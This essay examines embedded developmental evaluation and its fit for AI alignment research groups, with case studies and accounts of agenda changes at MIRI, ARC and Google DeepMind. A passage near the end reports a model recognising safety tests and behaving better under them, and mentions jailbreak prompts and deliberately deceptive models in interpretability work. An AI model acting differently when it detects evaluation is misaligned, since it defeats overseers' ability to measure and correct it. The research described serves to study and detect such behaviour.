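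Quick evidence is often weak. Suppose that 12 of the next 20 arrivals come to breakfast, so attendance has risen from 45% to 60%. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 20 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 20) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. The rise is 15 points, so it could easily be luck. Mark Cabaj, a developmental evaluator whom Patton quotes, warns that the signals in such data are often faint and ambiguous, and that innovators are as eager as anyone to see patterns that are not there. A sensible rule would be to let weak evidence settle only choices that are cheap to reverse. The school can keep the escort for another month on these figures, but they would not justify buying a minibus.

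### From evidence to the next question

Dozois and colleagues want the whole team to interpret the evidence, because people who have worked through findings themselves are more likely to act on them. They suggest questions for the discussion, such as which cases don't fit the pattern and what else could explain it. Social Impact, by contrast, acknowledges that Patton's original idea was for the evaluator to help others do the analysis, but says that in its experience at USAID the evaluator was best placed to lead it and draft the recommendations.

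Patton supports his emphasis on interpretation with a study by the management scholars Kathleen Sutcliffe and Klaus Weber. They concluded that how senior executives interpreted their business environment mattered more for performance than how accurate their data were. This may justify spending time on interpretation, but it does not show that people with a stake in the answer interpret data well. An evaluator could write down their own interpretation before the meeting and then let the team argue with it. Readers of the log could then see whose view prevailed.

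The evaluator then has to make sure the team uses the finding when it makes a decision. According to Dozois and colleagues, this may mean asking a well-timed question, asking the group to pause a discussion that is moving too fast, or reminding it of what it agreed earlier. They advise evaluators to intervene sparingly and deal with the most urgent problems first, because a team that hears about every fault will soon want to get rid of its evaluator. For a complicated problem, they recommend making one small change and seeing what happens before trying another.

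After the decision, the evaluator revises the questions. Patton uses Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's distinction between single-loop learning, in which people correct errors against a fixed aim, as a thermostat does, and double-loop learning, in which they also question the assumptions behind the aim. Suppose the school gets most of the new arrivals to breakfast, and the evaluator then learns that the hostel was feeding them all along and that they come because they know nobody at the school. The evaluator could still count breakfasts accurately, but should now ask how to help new children make friends.

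Because the questions change, nobody can price the whole evaluation at the start. Patton recommends a separate budget for each stage, with options for the client to choose between. Dozois and colleagues commit to broad deliverables, such as three sessions a year to interpret evidence, but not to the number of hours each task will take. They admit this can be a bit scary for funders. Staged budgets keep a client from paying for a survey that no longer matters. But the evaluator has to win approval again at every stage, and if the team controls the money, that approval comes from the people being evaluated.

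### The case against an embedded evaluator

In a table comparing the two kinds of evaluator, Patton writes that a traditional evaluator's credibility "depends on independence," while a developmental evaluator's "depends on a mutually respectful relationship." Critics can accept this description of developmental evaluators as accurate and still see it as a reason to distrust them.

Suppose an embedded evaluator tells an alignment group that its probes are responding to the wording of the questions, and argues for dropping them. The researchers agree. A year later, the funder asks the evaluator whether the group was right to change course, and the evaluator has to judge their own advice. This is likely to happen often, because Patton describes a developmental evaluator as "fully participating in decisions".

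YouthScape shows how hard such a judgment is to check. At four of five sites, the evaluators thought the steering committee was slowing the work down and helped the group adopt what Dozois and colleagues call a more adaptive structure. The new structures may well have been better, but this verdict comes from a guide by people who worked on the programme, and it rests on the observations of evaluators who had helped make the change.

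Embedded evaluators also need the team's goodwill, since they learn little without it. One YouthScape evaluator told her team that some of its practices had to change, and was to some extent punished for it. She had to keep working with the same people, unlike an evaluator who can deliver bad news in a summative report and leave. Dozois and colleagues add that evaluators on an organization's own staff may find it harder to speak frankly because they need to keep their jobs.

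The evaluator may also share the team's beliefs. Patton expects a developmental evaluator to support the innovators' values and vision, but he observes in the same chapter that visionary leaders tend to surround themselves with believers. An evaluator the leaders choose for being supportive may be another believer. This matters in alignment research because people disagree about which problems are worth working on. An evaluator who accepts a group's account of AI risk can notice that a probe is failing, but is less likely to ask whether a working probe would make anyone safer.

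In the 1970s, Scriven proposed almost the opposite, goal-free evaluation, in which evaluators avoid learning what a programme is meant to achieve and keep contact with its staff to a minimum. They look for whatever effects the programme has. Scriven worried that evaluators who know the goals will look mainly where the staff want them to look, and that familiarity with the staff will make them sympathetic. An embedded evaluator cannot work this way because they help set the goals.

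The usual worry about embedded evaluators is that they will be too lenient, but an evaluator whose job is to support development may also be biased toward change. The evaluator can point to a pivot as evidence of influence, but has little to point to when a group keeps its agenda for another year. Some agendas need years of dull persistence, and an evaluator with this bias would push a group to abandon them early while sincerely believing that the evidence supported the change.

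### Three replies

Evaluators who defend the embedded role argue that working closely with a group lets them see things outsiders miss, and this is true of decisions. If an evaluator needed almost a year to learn where a group really made its choices, a visitor who spends two days reading minutes and interviewing the director is unlikely to find out. An embedded evaluator can also record what people expect before a result comes in, which nobody can reconstruct reliably afterwards.

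But knowing more about a group does not make an evaluator more willing to report what they know, and an evaluator can also learn things without being close to the group. *Why it is a challenge and a privilege to undertake a developmental evaluation* (Astill-Brown, 2021) describes work on an evaluation of a government grant to a faith-based aid organization. The evaluators asked seemingly simple questions, such as what the problem was and for whom, and people felt criticized. An insider might have stopped asking such questions. Astill-Brown thinks that both donor and grantee will be grateful in the end, and admits that this is arrogant. He wants the evaluator to be a "critical friend", which describes the job well, but a friend has an obvious reason to soften the criticism.

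Patton also replies that developmental evaluators follow the same professional standards as other evaluators. His table contrasting developmental evaluation with other evaluation has the same entry on standards and ethics for both. The standards he cites require accuracy and propriety as well as usefulness, and the American Evaluation Association's principles add honesty and respect for the people involved.

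These standards forbid lying and careless work, but the objection also applies to honest and careful evaluators, who can be biased without knowing it. Dozois and colleagues concede that closeness can compromise objectivity. They advise evaluators to study common biases, reflect on their own beliefs, consult a mentor and check their impressions with people whose experience differs from theirs. Most of these remedies depend on the evaluator noticing that something might be wrong. The standards also offer less protection if the evaluator has never trained in them, and Dozois and colleagues say that the best evaluator may not have a background in evaluation.

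Patton also names "professional boundary management" as an essential skill for developmental evaluators, because they work so closely with the team for so long. He does not specify where the boundaries should be, so a funder could reasonably ask for some definite ones. For example, the evaluator might advise on an agenda change but have no vote on it. They might record their recommendations in the decision log, so that readers can see which choices they influenced, and keep the right to add a dissenting note that the team cannot edit. Such rules would be better protection than skill alone, because an evaluator who fears losing their contract may know where the boundary is and still not defend it.

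Patton also cites research showing that people judge an evaluation's credibility partly by how well the evaluator involves them and runs the process. This helps to explain why a team acts on what the evaluator reports, but funders and other outsiders who took no part in the process and have no relationship with the evaluator need some other reason to believe the findings. Much of the dispute about credibility comes from failing to distinguish these two audiences.

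An embedded evaluator can be honest, rigorous and well informed, but they are not independent about choices they helped make. They can still keep an accurate record of those choices, but they are not the right person to lead an inquiry into them.

### Safeguards

Several arrangements could reduce the problem.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second reporting line, to someone outside the team | The team burying a finding, or dismissing the evaluator for it | Researchers may confide less |
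| A fixed term that nobody can renew | An evaluator who pleases the team to keep the job | Friendship, and shared beliefs |
| Outside review of the evaluator's records | Claims without data, and findings dated after the decision | Whatever the evaluator never wrote down |
| Separate people for advice and judgment | An evaluator who judges their own advice | The judge knows less about the work, and costs extra |

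Social Impact describes something close to a second reporting line. The evaluator sits with the programme team but works for the organization that holds the evaluation contract. An administrator there oversees the work, checks its quality and deals with conflicts, and the funder can step in if necessary. This would probably have helped the YouthScape evaluator who suffered for speaking up. But it falls short of independent oversight, because the administrator may also help with the evaluation and the organization presumably wants the funder's next contract. Social Impact suggests that different people could handle the management and the technical help, which would be an improvement.

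A second reporting line, to the funder, works only if everyone knows in advance what the evaluator will report. A reasonable rule would be to keep half-formed ideas and casual remarks private but report any attempt to suppress a finding. Without such a rule, researchers will assume the funder hears everything and will hold their real discussions without the evaluator.

Fixed terms need to be fairly long. If it can take a year to earn a team's trust, a one-year term would end just as the evaluator became useful. The contracts that Dozois and colleagues have worked on ran for about three years on average, which seems sensible. Staged budgets can undo the benefit of a fixed term because each new stage is in effect a renewal, so someone outside the team should approve each one.

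Outside review probably takes the fewest resources of the four, if the evaluator has kept a proper log. A reviewer could pick ten entries, check them against the original data, and count how many record bad news. If an evaluator has spent two years with a research group and recorded no unwelcome findings, then unless the group is exceptional, the evaluator has stopped looking for them. The reviewer should also talk to people who have left the group, since they may know what is missing from the log and have less reason to protect anyone.

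Only the last safeguard in the table removes the conflict. The other three make the embedded evaluator's evidence more likely to be sound, but the evaluator is still judging their own advice. The Minnesota programme did not separate the roles, since the evaluators on its design team also supplied the account of results that informed the foundation board's funding decisions. A funder sat on the same team, which may have made the board happier with this arrangement, but it meant that the funder had also helped to design the programme, so the board had even less independent evidence.

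A separate judge could borrow from Scriven and look first at what the group has produced, without knowing what it was trying to do, to form a provisional view of its value. The judge would then read the decision log to find out whether the group had good reasons for its choices. A judge who reads the log first is likely to see the work as the group sees it.

### Embedded evaluators in AI companies

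People in AI have recently begun to use "embedded evaluator" for a different job. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded third-party evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to having them whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

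These third-party evaluators would also work inside an organization, but they would check a company's safety practices on behalf of people outside it, not help it choose what to study. A developmental evaluator works for the team and succeeds if the team makes better decisions, whereas a third-party evaluator might do an excellent job and the company might still regret letting them in. An alignment group that hires a developmental evaluator should not tell its funders that it has accepted third-party oversight.

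Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A visiting auditor is easier to keep independent than an embedded evaluator, but will see less of what happens between visits.

Third-party evaluators in AI companies will face some of the same pressures as the YouthScape evaluators. They will depend on staff for information and will probably come to like some of them. They will also notice ways to improve the company's safeguards, and it would be strange to forbid them from suggesting these. But if the company adopts their suggestions, someone else should check whether the new safeguards work.

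## What case studies of developmental evaluation have found

Most published accounts of developmental evaluation describe a single case, usually in health, education or aid. They give fairly good evidence that teams that wanted an embedded evaluator use what the evaluator tells them. There is much less evidence that this improves the teams' work.

### Three pilots at USAID

*Developmental Evaluation in Theory versus Practice* (Esper, Fatehi and Baylor, 2021) examines the three pilots, run between November 2016 and September 2019, on which Social Impact based its guide. The researchers belonged to the consortium responsible for the pilots but did not conduct the evaluations. They drew on more than 100 hours of interviews, 465 pages of qualitative data and 30 surveys.

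Each pilot lasted 9 to 22 months and had one full-time evaluator, a supporting administrator and a contact at USAID. The first evaluator worked in Phnom Penh with a network of nearly 60 organizations that wanted more Cambodian children to live in safe families, and looked at how well the organizations worked together. The second joined an innovation hub at USAID's headquarters in Washington, where six teams wanted to know whether people kept using the innovations the agency promoted. The third was supposed to help five teams in a large USAID bureau manage their knowledge during a reorganization.

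Esper and colleagues call a developmental evaluation successful if it "captured, promoted, and enabled utilization" of what people learned along the way. By that standard, the first two pilots succeeded and the third did not. The researchers used outcome harvesting to find out what the two successful pilots had changed, starting from observed changes and working backwards to what contributed to them. The evaluators filled in a log every month and discussed it with the researchers, who later asked other people involved to confirm a selection of the outcomes.

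| | Cambodian network | Innovation hub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes recorded | 17 | 22 |
| Outcomes where the evaluator helped people use what they had learned | 11 | 14 |
| Good for the programme in the short term | 11 | 17 |
| Bad for it | 2 | 0 |
| Both good and bad | 4 | 5 |
| Commonest kind of change | Institutions and policy (7) | Knowledge and capability (9) |

The evaluator helped people put a lesson to use in 25 of the 39 outcomes, and only recorded or promoted the lesson in the other 14. The researchers also deserve credit for reporting that six of the 17 Cambodian outcomes did the programme at least some short-term harm.

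The counts are less reliable than they look, though. Esper and colleagues widened the definition of an outcome to include products of the evaluation itself, so a document that the evaluator wrote could count as one. Most of the raw material came from the evaluators. Once other people had confirmed some of the outcomes under a theme, the researchers treated the rest as indirectly confirmed because the outcomes were connected. That inference is weak, because a colleague's confirmation that a survey led to a new kind of meeting is little evidence that the meeting led to a new policy.

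A bigger problem is that a team can meet this definition of success by using every finding and still make the wrong decision. The Cambodian evaluation could have fully met it without one more child living in a safe family. The definition also ignores the cost of a full-time evaluator and the chance that people would have learned the same things without one. In a survey at the innovation hub, 11 of 15 participants rated their evaluation much better than more traditional kinds, partly because the feedback came promptly. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than whether the evaluation improved decisions.

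Esper and colleagues also rated each pilot on Patton's eight principles, giving one point for each principle the pilot applied, half a point for each it partly applied and nothing for the rest. The innovation hub scored eight out of eight and the Cambodian pilot seven. The pilot that never got past its start-up phase still scored three. It got half a point for rigour, for instance, because the evaluator had gathered what data she could when people gave her access. The ratings seem to reflect an evaluator's efforts as much as anything the evaluation achieved, and one of the evaluators helped review them.

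The Cambodian pilot lost half a point on co-creation and half a point on timely feedback, both because USAID sometimes wanted to see the findings before the participants did. A funder that insists on reading everything first can therefore damage the evaluation it is paying for, even if it doesn't intend to change a word.

### Why evaluations stall

The third pilot began with strong support. Then the reorganization left people unsure what the programme would become, and many, including leaders, moved on. The evaluator started in December 2018, around the time of a record-long US government shutdown. All the staff worked from home during office renovations, and nobody settled which team she should sit with. She and the bureau never agreed on what the evaluation should cover. The staff came to see her as an "extra set of hands" for one-off tasks. This is a risk when new evaluators do small,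 useful jobs to win people over, a practice Esper and colleagues describe elsewhere with approval.

Esper and colleagues blame the reorganization most, and suggest that a programme can be too uncertain for developmental evaluation. They report Patton's comment that the approach needs a "coherent organizational context", and add that it works best with well-defined goals and a clear administrative structure. The point about goals is awkward, because developmental evaluation is meant for work whose goals are still taking shape.

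One way to reconcile the two is to say that the work can be uncertain as long as the way the organization is run isn't. A research group can have no idea which agenda it will follow next year and still know exactly who will decide. The bureau was uncertain about both. This distinction seems right, but someone has to say in advance how much turmoil is too much. Otherwise advocates can attribute both successes and failures to complexity, and no case could count against the approach.

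The bureau's troubles were not unusual. For his thesis *Developmental Evaluation: The Experience and Reflections of Early Adopters* (2011), Mark Cabaj interviewed 18 evaluators who had used the approach, two thirds of them in Canada. Several had used it only once, and one had used it more than 50 times. Most said they normally worked in less than ideal conditions. Six described work that went on hold or had to start again after key people left.

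Some of their evaluations never really began. One evaluator spent months with a large human services organization that was planning a project for homeless people. Whenever he found something suitable to develop, the client said it wasn't very important, and they eventually gave up. Another evaluator lost a contract for departing from the original work plan, even though the project and the people involved had changed a great deal. Apparently she had done what a developmental evaluator is supposed to do, but the client had wanted something else.

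Cabaj found a practice that one interviewee called cocooning. She worked on an agricultural project whose foreign donor required targets and measurable results that the team could not yet specify. The team ran two evaluations side by side, one to complete the donor's template and the other to collect stories of significant change from local partners. It used the stories to make decisions. Another interviewee had met officials who quietly encouraged this kind of arrangement, advising, "just fill in the form but don't tell me what you do".

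Cocooning protects a team's freedom to change course, but the donor reads one account of the project while the team uses another to make decisions. A funder who demands fixed targets from an exploratory project may get them but learn very little about why the project did what it did. Cocooning also depends on someone inside the funding body who is willing to take risks, and one interviewee said such people tend to burn out.

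More than half of the interviewees were unsure what they were accountable for, or whether they were accountable to the funder, the team or whoever had signed the contract. Two thought that the distinction between formative and developmental evaluation hardly mattered in practice. Nobody offered a fundamental criticism of the approach, but as Cabaj acknowledges, this may be because he only interviewed people who had chosen to use it. He found many of them through Patton's workshops and training, and Patton suggested names. Cabaj did not interview the teams these evaluators worked for or ask whether anyone had used the findings.

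He also did most of the interviews before Patton's 2010 book came out, so some of the confusion may since have cleared up, but the practical obstacles remain. *What Supports and Constrains the Implementation of Robust and Rapid Evaluation*, a recent study of local government public health teams, lists high staff turnover, austerity and short political cycles among the reasons developmental approaches are hard to sustain. It adds that the insights they produce can be hard to report to funders who want evidence of impact.

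### Programmes that are still being designed

Developmental evaluation seems easier to use when a team has not yet built anything. In *Insights on Using Developmental Evaluation for Innovating*, Lam and Shulha (2015) followed an educational programme from the first idea to a pilot. The programme appears to be the Assessment Pilot Initiative, which Lam describes in a thesis, *A Case Study on the Use of Developmental Evaluation for Innovating*. The team faced uncertainty throughout the process, and data helped to resolve it so that they could move on. According to Lam and Shulha, the work centred on definition, delineation, collaboration, prototyping, illumination and reality testing, rather than following a fixed sequence of stages.

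This is a clear example of preformative use, in which the evaluator and clients created the programme together. The study can show that they used evidence in the design, but it follows the programme only as far as the pilot, which is too early to tell whether the finished programme would work.

In several studies published since the start of 2025, evaluators also used developmental evaluation early and then moved to another kind of evaluation. *Insights From Developmental and Formative Evaluations* describes a housing programme whose evaluators first helped the designers decide whom to admit and how to adapt existing schemes to a short-term rent subsidy, then switched to formative evaluation once the pilot had started. *Developing programme theory for a place-based, systems change approach* describes how the evaluators of Kailo, an adolescent mental health programme, used developmental evaluation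 to work out how the programme might produce its effects, before a later evaluation of its impact. Neither team treated developmental evaluation as a substitute for finding out whether the programme worked.

Other recent uses of the label are looser. In *An Evaluation of the Chicago Public Schools Gender Inclusivity Professional Learning Community*, programme staff wanted data to make changes for the following year. That timetable is sensible for a school district, but it is far slower than the couple of weeks Patton has in mind, and many evaluators would call the evaluation formative. The public health study applies the label to the evaluation of a stop-smoking service that was moving from face-to-face appointments to the telephone. Staff collected data on their outreach and discussed them with evaluators in six sessions over 12 months. The study describes its purpose as evaluating the outreach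 "formatively".

Evaluators have also used the approach on a finished product. In New Brunswick, Canada, the lead evaluator of an electronic health record worked closely with the company that built it and the government department that introduced it. One central aim, according to *Exploring Patient Empowerment and Health System Outcomes Associated With MyHealthNB*, was to measure the system's impacts. So a developmental evaluation can include questions about impact, but outsiders may have reason to doubt the answers when the evaluator has planned the study with the developer.

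### A research centre

None of these cases is about research. A few searches found no published developmental evaluation of an AI alignment group, but they were too brief to rule one out. A group could also easily have hired a developmental evaluator without publishing anything, or given the job to someone with a different title.

The closest comparison found so far is a medical research centre in Australia. It came from two searches of PubMed, a database that would miss most work on physics or computer science departments, for example. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the centre from 2015 to 2019 to improve primary healthcare for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Members from universities, health services and government departments met twice a year to plan projects and share results.

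Bailie, Laycock and colleagues (2020), in *Using developmental evaluation to enhance continuous reflection, learning and adaptation*, describe how the evaluation worked. A research fellow inside the centre drew on minutes, attendance lists, project applications and feedback from meetings. Larger reviews took place in the second and fourth years. The fourth-year review included 28 interviews, then 36 more to follow up on what had emerged.

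The evaluators found that too few Indigenous people were coming to the meetings. The centre began to invite them by telephone instead of email and set aside money for them to attend. It also appointed another Indigenous researcher to its leadership and decided that every new project should have an Indigenous leader or co-leader. When the evaluators found that health service staff needed a bigger part in the meetings, the centre gave them time to present their own work. It also made small changes to get more people to read the newsletter, adding pictures and sending it out on a Tuesday or Thursday, at ten in the morning or two in the afternoon.

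Participation by Indigenous people and organizations rose from 27% at the first meeting to 44% at the last, according to Bailie, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological pluralism for better evaluations of complex interventions*. The telephone calls and the money plausibly helped. But the centre made many changes over those years, and nobody can say how much each contributed, or how much participation would have risen anyway as members got to know each other. Some members had already been working together for more than 15 years when the centre opened.

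The evaluation also changed. Members told the evaluators how much the centre's shared principles mattered to them, so the evaluators added a study of how people applied those principles, with 35 interviews. They added another study when they realized they had no good way to describe what made a centre of this kind work. They also mapped who wrote papers with whom. By the end they were using four approaches, and Bailie and colleagues think no single one would have given as full a picture. They admit that the combination can strain an evaluation's resources.

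Most of the changes concerned how the centre ran. The feedback affected who led projects, who came to meetings and how results reached policy-makers. Members also refined their research priorities together, but they were choosing among projects within quality improvement, the field that the centre existed to study. That is very different from an alignment group discovering a flaw in its probes and having to decide whether to abandon them. The centre is good evidence that a research organization can work with an embedded evaluator for five years and act on the feedback, but it is weak evidence that the evaluator would help with an agenda change.

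The funder also did not learn from the developmental evaluation what the research had achieved. The centre did not ask the research fellow for an overall verdict, and a separate impact and economic evaluation covered particular research projects. The centre reported results including 90 peer-reviewed papers and nearly $32 million in further collaborative grants, but these are outputs, and there was no similar centre without an evaluator to compare them with.

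The research fellow also managed projects for the centre, so the objections to embedded evaluators apply here with some force. Bailie and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the evaluation, conclude that it "aligned strongly" with Patton's principles.

### How strong the evidence is

Much of what we know about developmental evaluations comes from people who took part in them or had another stake in them. USAID paid for the research on its own pilots, and Esper and colleagues thank Patton as a reviewer. FSG's *Evaluating Social Innovation* openly argues for the approach. It draws on more than 70 articles and papers and on interviews with 19 funders and evaluators who were already trying the approach.

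Insiders can write honestly about failure, as the account of the third pilot shows, and they know things that an outsider would struggle to discover. A more serious problem is that some cases are never written up. Some of the evaluations that Cabaj heard about faded away, and papers on them are unlikely. The published cases have usually been screened at the start as well. The USAID consortium considered several programmes and took only three as far as start-up, after checking that each was interested and ready, so even the pilot that failed had looked promising.

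The number of papers can also make the evidence look broader than it is. *Evaluating for learning and sustainability (ELS) framework*, a recent review, uses a quotation that appears to come from the Australian research centre to support the claim that embedded evaluators provide real-time feedback. If so, treating the review as separate support would count the same research fellow twice.

Szijarto (2019), in *Mediating Social Change*, examined four cases, on at-risk youth, college for low-income children, the arts in cities and agricultural innovation. She noted how little empirical research there was on how someone in the evaluator's position helps a group learn and then turn what it learns into changes. She also pointed out that the conditions that make it important for a group to keep learning also make it hard for the group to learn, a paradox the USAID bureau illustrates well.

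These studies can show that people used feedback, because participants can name a finding and the decision that followed. None of them compares teams that had a developmental evaluator with similar teams that did not, so they can't show that teams achieved more because of the evaluator. Esper and colleagues say they are confident in their findings despite having only three pilots, because the same administrator supported all three. Sharing an administrator makes the pilots easier to compare with each other, but all three had an evaluator, and another administrator might have had different results.

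In principle, a funder could test developmental evaluation fairly by finding groups that all want an evaluator and randomly choosing which ones get one. Suppose half of the groups would make good progress on their own and 70% would with an evaluator, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, the funder would need about 90 groups with an evaluator and 90 without. Alignment research probably doesn't have that many independent groups willing to take part.

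A smaller trial could measure something the evaluator could affect more directly, such as how many weeks a group takes to drop a method after the first good evidence against it. Because each group would supply a number instead of a yes or no, a large enough difference might be detectable with far fewer groups. The trial would test whether the evaluator changed the groups' decisions, but not whether their research improved. In the case studies, the evidence that the evaluator changed decisions is mostly the word of the people involved.

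## How alignment groups change their agendas

None of the published case studies follows an alignment group through an agenda change, but some groups have publicly explained their own changes. Two of the fullest accounts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. In both, people explain decisions they made themselves, so the accounts are better evidence of what a group said it believed than of why it acted.

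Agenda changes differ in what the group replaces:

| What the group replaces | What it usually keeps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem | Its broad mission | MIRI stops trying to hasten advanced AI and starts trying to make it safe, around 2003 |
| The method | The problem | MIRI gives up its main hope for an alternative to today's machine learning, 2020 |
| The expected route to a safety benefit | Skills and tools | Google DeepMind's team stops trying to understand whole models, 2025 |
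| Its function | Its mission and some of its staff | MIRI puts policy and communication ahead of research, 2023 |

A group that changes its function replaces most of its agenda at once, and may stop being mainly a research group.

### A new problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into this and decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. MIRI (2024) describes this change in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and says that it should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

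Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument, not an experiment. This is normal in theoretical work, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. MIRI kept none of its early work, and it now wants governments to halt the kind of progress it first tried to speed up.

### A new method

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on its Agent Foundations agenda. Its researchers used mathematics to study how a system could reason about a much larger world that contains it. One result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

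In 2017 MIRI added a second line of work. Developers build today's AI models by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors, and the resulting network is very hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation for powerful AI, one that people could understand from the start. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described this as the same sort of problem that MIRI had always worked on, approached from new angles (Soares, 2018). He wanted researchers to test their intuitions quickly by writing software, and he thought good engineers could now contribute, in addition to a rare kind of mathematician.

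Soares was optimistic, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually open up the whole list of basic alignment problems. He also warned that this was "blue sky" research, and that for now people would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments. He said staff had views about which early feats would signal progress. A published list of those feats would have helped outsiders.

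In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he had found that researchers thought more freely when they did not expect to publish. He acknowledged that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

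In December 2019 MIRI, which had doubled its research team in two years, asked donors for $1 million and reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought progress was too slow given how soon developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

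MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that its new research directions had produced less concrete progress than MIRI expected and that it would look for others. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others started new experiments. MIRI continued its Agent Foundations work, so the change affected only one of its methods.

MIRI also partly credits its living arrangements for the move away from the 2017 work. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in fairly rural places, where they felt they got feedback sooner and abandoned ideas more readily. MIRI calls the move the biggest example of this. The influence of the living arrangements does not make the decision wrong, but the same evidence might have taken longer to have an effect in the Berkeley office.

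The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, also changed its method but kept working on much the same problem. It began with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has when people cannot check the answer. For example, a model that guards a vault might detect that a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera. ARC later turned to heuristic arguments, which are formal explanations of a network's behavior that are held to a lower standard than proofs. It hoped that such an explanation could reveal when a model had produced a reassuring answer for an unusual reason.

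### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's team changed its method after an experiment. It works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that researchers train to break down a model's internal activity into recognizable parts. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes this activity at one point, an SAE approximates it as

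*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept that a person can name, such as "this text is in French".

The team had mostly judged its SAEs by how close the approximation was and how few features it needed. Neither measure shows whether an SAE is useful. In early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported comparing SAEs with ordinary linear probes on a practical task, detecting when a user wants a model's help with something harmful. Linear probes learn from labelled examples and can use all of *x*.

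The team expected the SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe may pick up on accidental features of its training data, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to. The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts used jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) that were absent from the training set. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

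The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, but further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' approximations of *x*. These did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on *x* itself, which suggests that the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

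This is good evidence because the researchers chose a task on which they thought SAEs might win, and tried to repair the SAEs before giving up on them. They also point out that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the SAEs had helped them find and remove accidental differences in the data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, that could have misled the linear probes. But this was only one task. Smith and colleagues say the results were disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a pivot, and that negative results from other projects also influenced them.

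In one of those projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both studies, so the second result is not fully independent of the first. Smith and colleagues also cite work by other researchers on making models forget information and on steering their behaviour.

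The team made SAE research a lower priority. It planned to study how models change during training, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to researching them if someone made significant progress on their core problems or found an especially important and tractable direction. Those conditions are reasonable but rather vague.

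Evidence against SAEs has continued to appear. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. This result makes the decision look better in hindsight, but it came too late to influence it.

### A new route to safety

Around the start of December 2025, the same team announced a broader change. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Researchers had planned to understand models first and then use that understanding for almost everything else in safety. They now choose a particular safety problem and learn as much about the model as they need to solve it.

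A project of the new kind starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help make AGI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The researchers then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models and which should indicate progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks before they look for a proxy task or move on.

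The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat it.

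This pivot mainly changed the team's approach, since it can still use many of the same skills and tools, but it also changed some of the problems the team works on. According to the team, newer models show more of the behaviour it wants to study, and most existing techniques work poorly on long chains of reasoning and complex environments. The team also says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, and would have progressed much faster if it had measured its SAE work with proxy tasks.

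When the team changed its approach, it also changed how it measures success, which makes the two plans hard to compare. The team thinks people should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how well it does on practical tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such comparisons favour whatever beats simple methods over whatever produces understanding. Someone who thinks full understanding will take 15 years and then bring its benefits all at once would not expect work toward it to win such comparisons now. The team partly answers this objection by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It also says it wants its work to be useful within about ten years.

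### A new function

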